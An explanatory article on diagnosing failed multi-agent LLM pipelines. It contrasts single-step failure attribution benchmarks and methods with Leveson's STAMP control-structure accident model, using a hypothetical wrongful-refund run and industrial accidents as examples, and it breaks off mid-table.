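# STAMP accident analysis and step-level blame in failed multi-agent LLM systems

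## What does it mean to diagnose a failed multi-agent pipeline?

A multi-agent pipeline is a group of AI agents, each running on a large language model (LLM), that divide a task, pass messages to one another and call software tools. When a pipeline fails, its developers have two quite different ways to find out what to change. Step-level blame picks out one agent and one step in the failed run and treats that step as the cause. STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model from safety engineering, explains an accident by the controls that should have kept the whole system within safe limits but did not. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson introduced it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, long before LLM agents existed.

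### Agents, harness and trace

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent, as defined in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), wraps one or more model calls with external interaction, so the model's output can trigger a web search, a database query or a payment. In a pipeline, each agent has its own role, instructions and tools. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) worked with a typical example, Magentic-One, a general-purpose team with an orchestrator that plans and directs the work, a coder that writes programs, an executor that runs them, and two others that read files and browse the web.

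Developers split work among several agents because a single agent struggles to hold many skills at once. The instructions for different skills conflict, and they all have to fit within the limited text a model can take in, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026). But once the work is split, each agent relies on what the others pass to it, so a made-up fact or a misrouted message can travel through several rounds before anything looks wrong.

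The harness is the ordinary software around the models. It builds their inputs, runs their tool calls and ends the run. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four parts that every harness must have: a loop that alternates reasoning, action and observation, an interface to the tools, a way to manage what enters the model's input, and control mechanisms such as limits and checks. A model can only produce text that requests a payment, and the harness carries the request out. This is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of "an agent" as a test of harness and model together. A fault can therefore be in code that involves no model.

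The trace, also called a log, transcript or trajectory, is the recorded sequence of messages, actions and tool results in one run. Anthropic distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, a flight-booking agent may finish by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation. A trace contains only what developers chose to record when they added logging code to the system. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) conclude from 90 studies that even detailed logs may not hold enough evidence for a diagnosis. They compare logging tools partly by whether the log includes an agent's permissions. Without these, a reader can see that an agent acted but cannot tell whether anything should have stopped it.

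### Why a failed run needs a diagnosis

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reported failure rates from 41% to 86.7% for pipelines built on GPT-4-era models. Current systems do far better on routine work, but they still fail. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that can issue refunds at the food-delivery company Meituan. It is a single agent, not a pipeline. Inspection confirmed failures in 4.60% of the inspected conversations when the agent ran on GPT-5.4, and in 1.97% when it ran on the team's own model after five rounds of retraining.

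A developer can see from the outcome that a run failed, but not what to repair. Jiang and colleagues sort confirmed failures by cause into five groups, each with its own remedy. If the model decided badly despite a sound policy and working tools, they retrain the model. If the policy or the prompt was wrong or ambiguous, they rewrite it. They send faults in a tool or the harness to the engineers who maintain that code, recalibrate the judge after a mistaken verdict, and use operational recovery for infrastructure faults such as timeouts. A wrong diagnosis does more harm than wasting time, because retraining a model on a failure that a broken tool caused would teach the model to work around the tool.

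Finding the cause by hand is slow. Epperson and colleagues interviewed five Microsoft developers, who print all the agents' messages to a console, save them as one text file and read it afterwards. Two failed runs in the same study had 71 and 90 messages, about 6,400 and 7,200 words, even though one of the tasks was only to find how many at-bats a Yankees player had in 1977. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labeled the agent and step responsible for each of 184 failures. This took about 84 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

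### The refund run

In a hypothetical example, a customer asks for a refund of 480 euros 20 days after the purchase. The policy in force allows refunds for 14 days, so the right answer is no.

1. The orchestrator delegates the request to the other agents.
2. The lookup agent returns last year's policy, which allows 30 days and ranks first in the search index.
3. The calculation agent applies that policy to the order date and computes a refund of 480 euros.
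4. The reviewer checks the arithmetic and approves. It has seen only a summary, and the summary gives no policy date.
5. The orchestrator orders the payment, and the harness pays.

Nothing crashed, and the arithmetic was right. The calculation agent and the reviewer both did what their roles required with the material they had.

The conditions for such a failure exist in real systems. Meituan's refund rules can change at any time, including while a model is in service, so Jiang and colleagues judge every failure against the policy in force when it happened. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) is a benchmark built from faults with nearly the same structure as the one in the refund run. Early in a workflow, Zhu and Pu planted a reference that was valid in general but wrong for the task. A later component correctly resolved the reference, which pointed to the wrong record, and the update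 to that record succeeded. Only a final check on the result, which the refund run lacks, exposed the mismatch. The planted reference was stale in 72 of the 216 faulty traces.

Ordinary testing might not have helped much. Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent that checks whether the reply is based on the policy the lookup tool fetched. The refund run would pass that check because its calculation is based on the fetched policy, even though that policy is the wrong one. The test also limits refunds to 100, which would have flagged the run, but only because the customer had bought something expensive.

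### Three explanations of the same run

The last erroneous step is the final wrong action before the failure became visible. In the refund run, that is step 5, where the orchestrator ordered a payment that the rules forbade. A developer who stops the diagnosis there will probably tell the orchestrator, in its prompt, to check the rules before it pays.

A decisive error is a mistake whose correction would have made the failed run succeed. The earliest one here is at step 2. If the lookup agent had returned the current policy, the calculation agent would have compared 20 days with 14, and no payment would have followed. Given this diagnosis, the developer would check the search index or the lookup agent's instructions.

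A control-structure explanation attributes a failure to the pipeline's control structure rather than to a particular step. The control structure consists of the hierarchy of controllers in and around the pipeline, the actions they can take, and the feedback they receive. In the refund run, no controller was responsible for ensuring that the policy was current. The lookup agent had to find a policy, the reviewer had to check arithmetic, and the harness paid on the orchestrator's order. The repair is to give a controller that duty and the information to carry it out, for instance by having the harness refuse any payment based on an expired policy.

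The three diagnoses can all be true at once, but they lead people to fix different things. Deleting last year's policy from the index would prevent a repeat of this run, but when the company next changes its rules, the 14-day policy will be the outdated document in the index, and the same kind of failure will be possible again. A developer could instead write a rule that automatically removes every superseded policy. That would fix the problem at step 2, but the rule is a control, whatever the diagnosis is called.

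### Which step people name

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a 2026 handbook, warns that assigning responsibility to the last visible error confuses detection with cause. People commonly blame the last step because that is where the failure shows.

Nobody seems to have counted how often developers do this. Automated tools can make the same error. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a diagnosis tool for coding agents. When the effects of an early mistake build up silently, the tool sometimes names the step where those effects are most obvious.

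Zhu and Pu found that language models can detect a failed run without being able to diagnose it. They gave five models versions of their traces reduced to roughly what standard monitoring formats would keep. The models could still tell failed runs from sound ones, scoring at least 99.5% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but they named the step where the fault began in at most 0.5% of cases. With the full traces, they named it in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model.

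Attribution research, which tries to automate such diagnoses, usually looks for the earliest decisive error. Zhang and colleagues established this target by counting the earliest mistake as the cause when correcting any one of several would have saved the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *CoLFA* (2026) adopt the same target. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) adds rules for borderline cases. Under one of them, a verifier that misses an earlier error does not replace the step that introduced it as the cause. The rules allow a note about the omission but give it no score, so a benchmark of this kind would disregard the reviewer's approval at step 4, which a STAMP analyst would want to ask about.

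*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) offers a rival definition, the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure. In the refund run that is probably step 5, because the orchestrator could still have refused before the money left. Researchers can therefore disagree about the step while agreeing that the answer should be one agent and one step. Qi and colleagues also write attribution in this form, but add that it extends naturally to several agents, several steps or a causal chain.

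### Cause and blame

"Blame" is a loose word for what these methods produce. Calling step 2 decisive means that the run would have succeeded if that action had been changed. This leaves open whether anyone was at fault, since the lookup agent returned the document that the index ranked first. When Zhang and colleagues speak of a "failure-responsible agent", they mean only that correcting its action would have rescued the task. For Jiang and colleagues, the responsible component is the one that needs repair.

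Moral blame also depends on what somebody could have known and should have done. Legal liability depends on contracts and statutes, and a trace cannot settle whether the company may reclaim the 480 euros from the customer. A control-structure explanation can lead to blame as easily as a step label can, since finding that "nobody had to check the policy" may prompt people to look for the manager who should have required the check. Leveson wanted accident models to "go beyond assigning blame" and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones.

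One practical question is whether STAMP should replace step-level blame in pipelines or supplement it. Another is whether STAMP suits pipelines whose controllers are language-model agents. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete, because computers have spread and people's roles have changed. Language-model agents may strain STAMP's own assumptions too. The reviewer in the refund run was supposed to be a safeguard, but it was also a language model. Its output could vary from one run to the next, and it could check only the summary it received.

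## How does step-level blame work, and is there always one step to find?

Step-level blame uses the test for a decisive error, which Zhang and colleagues defined formally. The test works well for a run with one mistake. In a run with several mistakes, the result can depend on what the other agents do after the correction, and researchers have handled this in different ways.

### The formal definition

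Zhang and colleagues consider systems in which agents take turns, so exactly one agent acts at each step. They write a run as a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

Here s_t is the state of the system at step t, a_t is the active agent's action at that step, and T is the point where the run ends. The outcome Z(τ) is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. A mistake is a pair (i, t), meaning that agent i took a wrong action at step t.

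To test a mistake, one replaces a_t with a correct action and leaves everything before step t unchanged. This intervention produces a new trajectory, τ^(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if the original run failed and the new one succeeds:

Δ(i,t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0, and Δ(i,t) = 0 otherwise

Several mistakes in the same run can pass this test. Zhang and colleagues then choose the earliest:

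(i*, t*) = the pair with the smallest t among all pairs for which Δ(i,t) = 1

In the refund run, correcting step 2, 4 or 5 passes the test. If the reviewer asks at step 4 which policy applies, it finds that the policy has expired and rejects the refund. If the orchestrator refuses to pay at step 5, the refund does not go out. Step 2 is the earliest, so the lookup agent gets the label. Step 3 does not count, because the calculation agent correctly applied the policy it had received. The reviewer arguably did its job correctly too, since that job was to check arithmetic, but excluding step 4 would not change the label.

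Blaming the earliest error is a convention. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) defend it in *StepFinder* by appealing to Occam's razor and to the way errors cascade through a run. The convention is reasonable for finding where the trouble began, but less obviously right for choosing a repair. For example, a reviewer that checks policy dates would stop bad policies from any source, while a better lookup agent would stop only its own errors.

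### When two mistakes overlap

Suppose the calculation agent also makes a mistake at step 3 and reads the order as 10 days old. The other steps are as before, and the company again pays 480 euros it does not owe.

Correcting step 2 now gives the calculation agent the 14-day policy, but the agent still grants the refund if it uses an order age of 10 days. Correcting step 3 alone also fails, because the correct age of 20 days falls within the old 30-day limit. The first single correction that prevents the refund is the reviewer's at step 4, provided the orchestrator accepts the rejection.

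This assumes that later agents repeat their mistakes even after an earlier step is corrected. Zhang and colleagues seem to assume they don't, since they describe later actions as "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If so, correcting step 2 also corrects the calculation agent's mistake about the date, and the label stays with the lookup agent.

| Action corrected | If later agents repeat their mistakes | If later agents act correctly |
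|---|---|---|
| Step 2: return the 14-day policy | Company pays | Company refuses |
| Step 3: read the order as 20 days old | Company pays | Company refuses |
| Step 4: reject the refund | Company refuses | Company refuses |
| Step 5: refuse to pay | Company refuses | Company refuses |
| Earliest decisive error | Step 4 | Step 2 |

Both readings have awkward consequences. If later agents repeat their mistakes, the lookup agent avoids the label only because another agent also made a mistake, even though the lookup agent did the same thing as in the original run. Philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. The old policy and the wrong date were each enough to produce the refund, so correcting only one would not have prevented it. This is a well-known problem for any definition of a cause as something without which the effect would not have happened.

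If the test assumes that every later agent acts correctly after the correction, even a harmless mistake can count as decisive. For example, the orchestrator might misspell the customer's name at step 1, with no effect on anything else. If the spelling were corrected and every later agent acted correctly, the run would succeed, so the misspelling would be the earliest decisive error. No sensible annotator would choose it, so in practice annotators must be using a stricter idea of which later mistakes the correction would have prevented.

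Re-running the pipeline would not fully settle this, because a language model can respond differently each time. If the calculation agent misread the date in three re-runs out of ten, correcting step 2 would make the run succeed 70% of the time, but the definition allows only a yes or no answer.

Later researchers have filled the gap in different ways. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* lets the run unfold after the correction, which is closer to the reading that selects step 4. For runs that no single correction would save, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, define the decisive error as the one whose correction reduces the failure most. Their example is a run in which three agents had to find the missing character in a piece of code. The browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on at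 step 9, and the assistant made up a solution at step 12. They chose step 12 because correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped without fully solving the problem.

To measure the reduction, their method corrects the steps cumulatively from the start of the run, and a language model simulates the outcome after each correction. The method selects the step whose correction brings the largest improvement. In the refund variant that would probably be step 3, because the refund disappears only once both the policy and the date are right. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* labels the step where failure becomes inevitable, which would probably be step 5. So any of the last four steps can be blamed, depending on the rule.

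There may also be no decisive error. Suppose the reviewer and the orchestrator both did exactly what their instructions required, so neither made a mistake. If the calculation agent would repeat its error, there is no single mistake whose correction would prevent the payment, so the set of decisive errors is empty even though the company lost 480 euros.

### The Who&When benchmark

The 184 failures that Zhang and colleagues' experts labeled make up the Who&When benchmark and come from 127 systems. An algorithm called CaptainAgent built 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other is the hand-built Magentic-One, whose 58 logs have 5 to 130 steps. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two collections of practical tasks for AI assistants, such as finding information on the web.

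The three experts discussed the labels they were unsure of until everyone agreed. Their instructions differed from the formal definition. They had to choose an agent first and then one of its steps, and if several agents had made mistakes, they had to choose the one with the most serious mistake. In the refund run, an expert might well consider the payment more serious than the search result and blame the orchestrator. The experts had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake, so a run with no decisive error would still receive a label.

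Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to reproduce the labels by three methods. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake and keeps halving that part until one step remains.

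The all-at-once method was best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, but averaged only 8.7% on steps. The step-by-step method was best at naming the step, with 14.2%, but named the right agent in only 32.1% of cases. Both results used GPT-4o, and the two best figures are often quoted together despite coming from different methods. Random guessing would have averaged 11.6% on steps. On the longest Magentic-One logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods came close to zero.

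The results look more useful when the exact step isn't needed. On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the label 43.1% of the time, which could save a developer some reading. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one with the most decisive errors across the whole set, so unreliable individual labels might still help a developer decide which agent to improve first.

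### How later methods trace an error

Much of the later work tries to separate the origin of an error from its consequences. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, CHIEF. A language model divides the log into subtasks and records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained. It then draws links between the subtasks, the agents and the individual steps, including links from each step to the earlier results it used.

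Next, the model writes a standard for each subtask: its goal, what it needed from earlier work, the evidence to check and the criteria for success. CHIEF works backward from the end of the run to find subtasks that missed their standard, then looks at the agents and steps within them. It checks whether each suspect step's input was already wrong and, if so, follows the data back to the point where a good input first became a bad result. It also ignores errors that a later step corrected.

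In the refund run, the graph would link the policy from step 2 to the calculation and then to the payment. Whether CHIEF blames step 2 would depend on the standard its model writes for the lookup. The lookup fails if the standard requires the policy now in force. If any version of the company's refund policy is enough, the lookup passes, and CHIEF has to look for a bad step elsewhere.

EMFA, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling*, starts at the step where the failure became visible and works backward to collect every earlier step whose information contributed to that result. A language model then goes through these steps in order and marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on or changed it, and where it was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Each search proposes at most two candidates. The model then judges,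 without rerunning anything, whether the run would have succeeded if each candidate had been repaired.

If several repairs would have worked, EMFA uses fixed rules about responsibility to choose among them, for example to decide whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the agent that carried it out. These rules are a sensible way to get an answer, but they are conventions about whom to blame, so an accurate tool has to learn them as well as the causes of failures.

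Both of EMFA's searches seem to matter. Removing the search for propagated errors cut its step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs from 32.8% to 1.7%. Removing the search for loops reduced accuracy only slightly on those logs, but cut it from 50.0% to 33.3% on the CaptainAgent logs.

Spectrum analysis is a statistical method that engineers have long used to find faults in ordinary software. They run the same task many times and look for actions that appear more often in failed runs than in successful ones. Wang and colleagues compared CHIEF with FAMAS, which applies this method to agent pipelines. FAMAS was better at finding the step to blame in the Magentic-One logs, but it used about 432,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per failure, compared with about 55,000 for CHIEF.

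The refund run would be a hard case for spectrum analysis. The search index ranks the old policy first, so every replay would probably retrieve the same document and end in the same payment. With no successful runs for comparison, the statistics could not separate one step from another. Spectrum analysis works better on failures that happen only some of the time.

AgenTracer uses a model trained specifically to assign blame, while DoVer intervenes in a run to test a suspected cause. StepFinder also uses a small trained model, which scores each step and is built to favor early ones. Removing that preference lowered its accuracy by about three percentage points on both parts of the benchmark. This may be because most failures begin with early decisions, but a preference for early steps would also help on any benchmark that labels the earliest decisive error.

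### How accurate attribution is now

The table compares step accuracy on Who&When. Some methods also receive the correct answer to the original question, which makes the task easier.

| Method | CaptainAgent logs | Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StepFinder (Zhu and colleagues) | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| FAMAS, with the correct answer | 23.8% | 41.4% |
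| CHIEF (Wang and colleagues) | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF, with the correct answer | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| DCFA, DeepSeek-R1, with the correct answer (Wang and colleagues) | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| Plain prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |

The last two rows come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They suggest that better language models have improved failure attribution about as much as better methods have. GPT-5.6 Terra, given a plain prompt with no graph or list of candidates, outscores EMFA running on GPT-4o. In the same tests, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the Magentic-One failures. Stronger models have come out since, so even these figures may be out of date.

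Small differences in score are not a reliable basis for ranking the methods. The percentages in Zheng and colleagues' tests are consistent with samples of 63 and 28 logs, about half of each part of the benchmark, so a single Magentic-One log changes the score by 3.6 points. Published scores can also be hard to reproduce. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* describes reproductions of four methods, including FAMAS and AgenTracer, that did not reach the accuracy their developers had reported.

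Current methods find the labeled step in about half of the short logs and in a third to two-fifths of the longer ones. That is far better than in 2025, but a developer who trusted the answer without checking it would often fix the wrong thing.

### Do models detect more than they report?

In an October 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues asked whether models fail at attribution because they lack the necessary information or because they do not use it when they answer. They tested seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At the end of every step in a log, they recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to pick out the labeled step from these activations.

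The probes found the right step much more often than the models did when prompted. On the CaptainAgent logs, the probes were right in 36.5% to 47.6% of cases, depending on the model, while the best prompt for each model was right in 11.1% to 23.8%. On the Magentic-One logs, the probes were right in 17.9% to 28.6% of cases, and the best prompts in 3.6% to 17.9%.

Zheng and colleagues then tried to use this information. Inside a language model, components called attention heads determine which parts of the earlier text affect what the model writes next. The researchers found some heads that tended to focus on the labeled step and others that strongly affected the step number in the answer. During a new diagnosis, they used votes from the first group to choose a step, then adjusted the second group to favor it. This technique, which they call grafting, beat the best prompt for every model on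 both parts of the benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about failures that their answers don't reflect. The grafting result supports this, since grafting changes the answer using signals already inside the model. But they trained the probes on labeled failures from the same benchmark and also used labels to choose the heads, while the prompted models had no such examples. A probe may therefore have learned where these experts tend to place blame, such as early in the run or on the browsing agent, as well as how to recognize a cause. Either way, the experiment measures agreement with one label per failure and cannot show whether that label was the only reasonable choice.

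### Do experts find the same step?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) questions whether a failure can usually be blamed on a single step. Its benchmark from March 2026, MP-Bench, contains 289 logs from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One systems. Three experts, each with at least five years of experience in AI, read every log independently. They marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. Unlike the Who&When experts, they did not have to agree on an answer afterward.

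The three experts often disagreed. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Disagreement between some pairs of experts reached about 60%. In and colleagues trace this to different ideas of how a task should go. If an agent starts by writing code, one expert may see a mistake because the agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts the plan and looks for a later error.

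Experts could disagree about the refund run in the same way. One who thinks a lookup agent should always check dates will mark step 2. Another who thinks search tools will sometimes return old documents, and that the reviewer should catch them, will mark step 4. They could agree on every fact in the trace and on what each correction would have changed.

The MP-Bench experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so a strict reader and a lenient one would differ even if they agreed on the main cause. The 60% figure is therefore not the rate at which experts would disagree about the earliest decisive error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* asked its experts for one agent and one step and found more agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their independent first labels scored 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. These experts also had full traces and a more detailed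 rule about responsibility. Better evidence and a shared convention can therefore reduce disagreement, although the convention may hide differences of opinion about what should have happened.

In and colleagues also make the stronger claim that single-label benchmarks have made language models look worse at attribution than they are. To test the models, they ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them. They asked each model for a diagnosis three times and ranked its answers in the same way. They compared the two rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the Magentic-One logs, against 0.13 for a random ranking, and 0.79 on the CaptainAgent logs, against 0.31.

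These scores show that the models often mark steps that experts also consider important, but not how much of the improvement comes from the new way of scoring. A ranking score of 0.44 is not comparable to a step accuracy of 44%, and In and colleagues' main results do not include single-label scores for the same models on the same logs. Most of their models were also newer than GPT-4o. The claim is still plausible, since a model that names a step marked by two of three experts should get some credit.

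Their advice to combine answers from models made by different companies is better supported. This worked better than asking one model three times, with scores of up to 0.50 on the Magentic-One logs and 0.82 on the CaptainAgent logs. The combined answer is a short list of steps to examine, which may be more useful to a developer than a single step.

### What a fuller trace adds

Some disagreements come from missing evidence. The Who&When logs record what each agent wrote, but not everything it received. If the refund run were logged this way, a reader would see the reviewer approve the payment and might conclude that it had been careless. The reviewer's input would show that the summary gave no policy date.

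*Seeing the Whole Elephant* measures how much having the full trace matters for attributing failures. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from CaptainAgent, Magentic-One and the coding agent SWE-agent. Each trace includes the complete input to every model call, tool call results, and the system's instructions and design. Before building the benchmark, the team examined the Who&When logs and judged that at least 21% of the failures could not be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone.

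The team gave a language model tools to look up individual steps in a trace. With outputs only, it named the right agent in 54% of cases and the right step in 17%. With full traces, these figures rose to 66% and 30%. The agents' inputs made the largest difference. Without them, step accuracy fell to 19%, even when the model had the description of the system. The model was GPT-4o, so part of the low accuracy in the original Who&When tests probably came from the logs.

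Fuller traces did not make early errors easy to find. In the Magentic-One runs, accuracy was 52% when the labeled step came in the last third of the run and 8% when it came in the first third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until other agents have made many reasonable decisions based on it.

Labels in TraceElephant also depend on each agent's role. If a verifier was supposed to catch an error and missed it, the verifier gets the label, because the run could still have recovered until that point. *LongRCA Bench* instead blames whichever agent introduced the error. To apply TraceElephant's rule to the refund run, an annotator would have to know whether the reviewer was supposed to check the policy. Neither the reviewer nor any other agent had that job. A full trace would show this, but the label must still name an agent.

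TraceElephant also lets researchers rerun a system from a chosen point, which comes closest to testing the decisive-error definition directly. A model proposes up to three suspect steps. The software replays the run to each one, changes the input so that the agent avoids the suspected mistake, and lets the system continue. This procedure raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%.

However, the replay stops three steps after the correction, so it tests whether the agents' behavior improves briefly, not whether the task succeeds. The team chose this limit partly because longer replays add more random variation. They had also found that many failures came from problems in the system's design, and that correcting a step often could not guarantee success over a long run. In such cases, a developer may correct the labeled step and the pipeline may still fail.

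## How does STAMP explain an accident?

Step-level blame treats a failed run as a chain of events with one link to correct. Investigators of plane crashes and chemical explosions have traditionally done much the same, tracing causes back from the loss until they reach an event they call the root cause. Leveson developed STAMP because she thought this method left out much of what engineers need to know to prevent the next accident.

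### Where the chain stops

A chain of causes has no natural beginning, because one can always ask what came before. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that the choice of root cause therefore depends on where the investigator stops. Investigators tend to stop at an event that looks familiar, breaks a rule, has a known remedy or is politically acceptable. They also stop when they run out of information, which often happens when the chain reaches a person. They can check the maintenance history of a broken part, but it is harder to find an event that caused somebody's decision.

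In 1994, US fighter jets shot down US Army helicopters over northern Iraq. The official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the radio frequency required in that area. As Leveson points out in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, the chain left out that the operation's commander had earlier exempted the helicopters from this requirement to reduce a different danger, so the pilots were following orders.

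The stopping point also affects what people repair. In June 1972 the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor collapsed, breaking control cables that ran through it, and the pilot needed extraordinary skill to land. Federal investigators recommended changes to the design. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it shut. In March 1974 the cargo door of a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died. The handler in 1972 may well have closed the door badly, but a repair aimed at handlers left the aircraft with a door that could look shut when it was not, and a floor whose collapse would cut the controls.

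People who agree on the events can still disagree about what connects them. Before a crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a pilot asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. The computer selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned toward the mountains. Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for the wrong entry, including that the pilot did not check the new course, that the printed chart used "R" for Rozo but the computer did not, and that no international standard required the two to match.

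### Hindsight bias

People who know how an accident ended find the warning signs obvious, overestimate how easily those involved could have foreseen the outcome, and give too much weight to broken rules. Workers depart from written procedures all the time, usually without harm, so an investigator who looks for a violation will nearly always find one. Leveson draws here on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. She recommends asking why an action made sense to the person at the time.

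People who label failed agent runs face the same problem, since they know before they start reading that the run failed. An agent's decision to trust a search result may look careless only because the annotator knows the result was wrong.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Leveson thinks event chains work best for accidents in which a part breaks and the damage spreads, and less well when every part does what its designers intended. For example, the software of NASA's Mars Polar Lander shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface because it treated a false signal from sensors in the landing legs as a landing. Nobody had told the programmers that the sensors could produce such a signal, so the software met its specification, and more reliable software would have shut the engines down at the same moment.

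Leveson's main industrial example is the explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014, which she reconstructs in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*. Operators were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst, the pellets that speed up the reaction inside. To prepare the new pellets, they circulated liquid ethylbenzene through two reactors and warmed it. The liquid should have soaked every pellet, but the flow of nitrogen was too low and the flow of ethylbenzene through the second reactor was unstable, so some pellets stayed dry. In these dry areas, the ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, and too little liquid was flowing past to carry the heat away. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect these hot spots. As the hot spots grew hotter, further reactions produced gas.

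Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel rose above its maximum level. An automatic device closed the route to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. A separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Debris landed as far as 800 metres away, and the blast and burning pellets hit two workers.

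Leveson emphasises that the protection devices worked as designed. The flare needed protection from liquid and the reactor needed a way to release gas, but under this design, protecting the flare could prevent the reactor from releasing gas.

The control system reset itself after the first high-level alarm that night but not after the second, so the gas route stayed closed. The Dutch Safety Board could not explain the difference, and in the earlier analysis Leveson advised a close look at the software. In her 2026 article, she lists the missing reset among the plant's design decisions. If the missing reset was a malfunction, something did fail at Moerdijk, although the design flaws would still need fixing.

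### From losses to a control structure

A STAMP analyst begins with the losses that people want to avoid. These include deaths and injuries, but also lost money, information or reputation, so a 480-euro refund that was not owed counts as a loss. The analyst then identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Leveson names two hazards at Moerdijk: exposure of people to toxic chemicals, and an explosion or fire. Engineers can try to keep a reactor from exploding, but they cannot control who is near it.

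Each hazard gives rise to safety constraints, which are limits that must hold for the system to avoid that hazard. One constraint at Moerdijk was that runaway reactions must not occur. A general constraint like this has to become specific duties. Leveson illustrates this with another chemical reactor, whose temperature must stay below a certain level. Its designers decide to cool it with a condenser, so water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. If software operates the valves, it must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open.

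The control structure divides these duties among controllers, which may be programs, people, departments or government agencies. Higher levels send down orders, rules and resources, and lower levels send back reports and measurements. Leveson draws one hierarchy for developing a system and another for operating it. Links connect the two because designers must tell operators what they assumed, and operators must report back what happened in practice.

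In STAMP, "control" includes company policies and shared habits as well as direct commands. Some controls don't need a controller. For example, a high-voltage circuit can run through the door that covers it, so opening the door cuts the power. Leveson calls this a passive control. An active control for the same danger needs a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to switch off the power, so it has more ways to fail.

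### The control loop

The control structure consists of feedback loops. A controller has a goal and a process model, which is its estimate of the state of what it controls. A control algorithm, which may be computer code or a person's working procedure, uses the process model to choose an action. An actuator carries out the action. Sensors measure the result, and this feedback updates the process model. In a home heating system, the thermostat's process model may contain little more than the current temperature and the desired one. If the room is too cold, the algorithm turns on the heater, and a thermometer measures the change.

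To enforce a safety constraint, a controller must meet four conditions, which Leveson adopts from control theory. It must have the right goal, be able to affect the process, have an adequate model of the process and be able to observe its state.

A control action is unsafe when it leads to a hazard, which can happen in four ways. A controller may take an action it should not, like the Moerdijk operators who added heat when the reactor was already too hot. It may fail to take a necessary action, like the plant's control system, which did not stop the process. It may act too early, too late or in the wrong order, as when the Mars lander's software shut down the engines. Or it may continue an action for too long or stop it too soon, like a driver who releases the brake before the car has stopped.

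The problem can start in any part of the loop. The examples in the table come from Leveson's book and her two accounts of Moerdijk.

| Part of the loop | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
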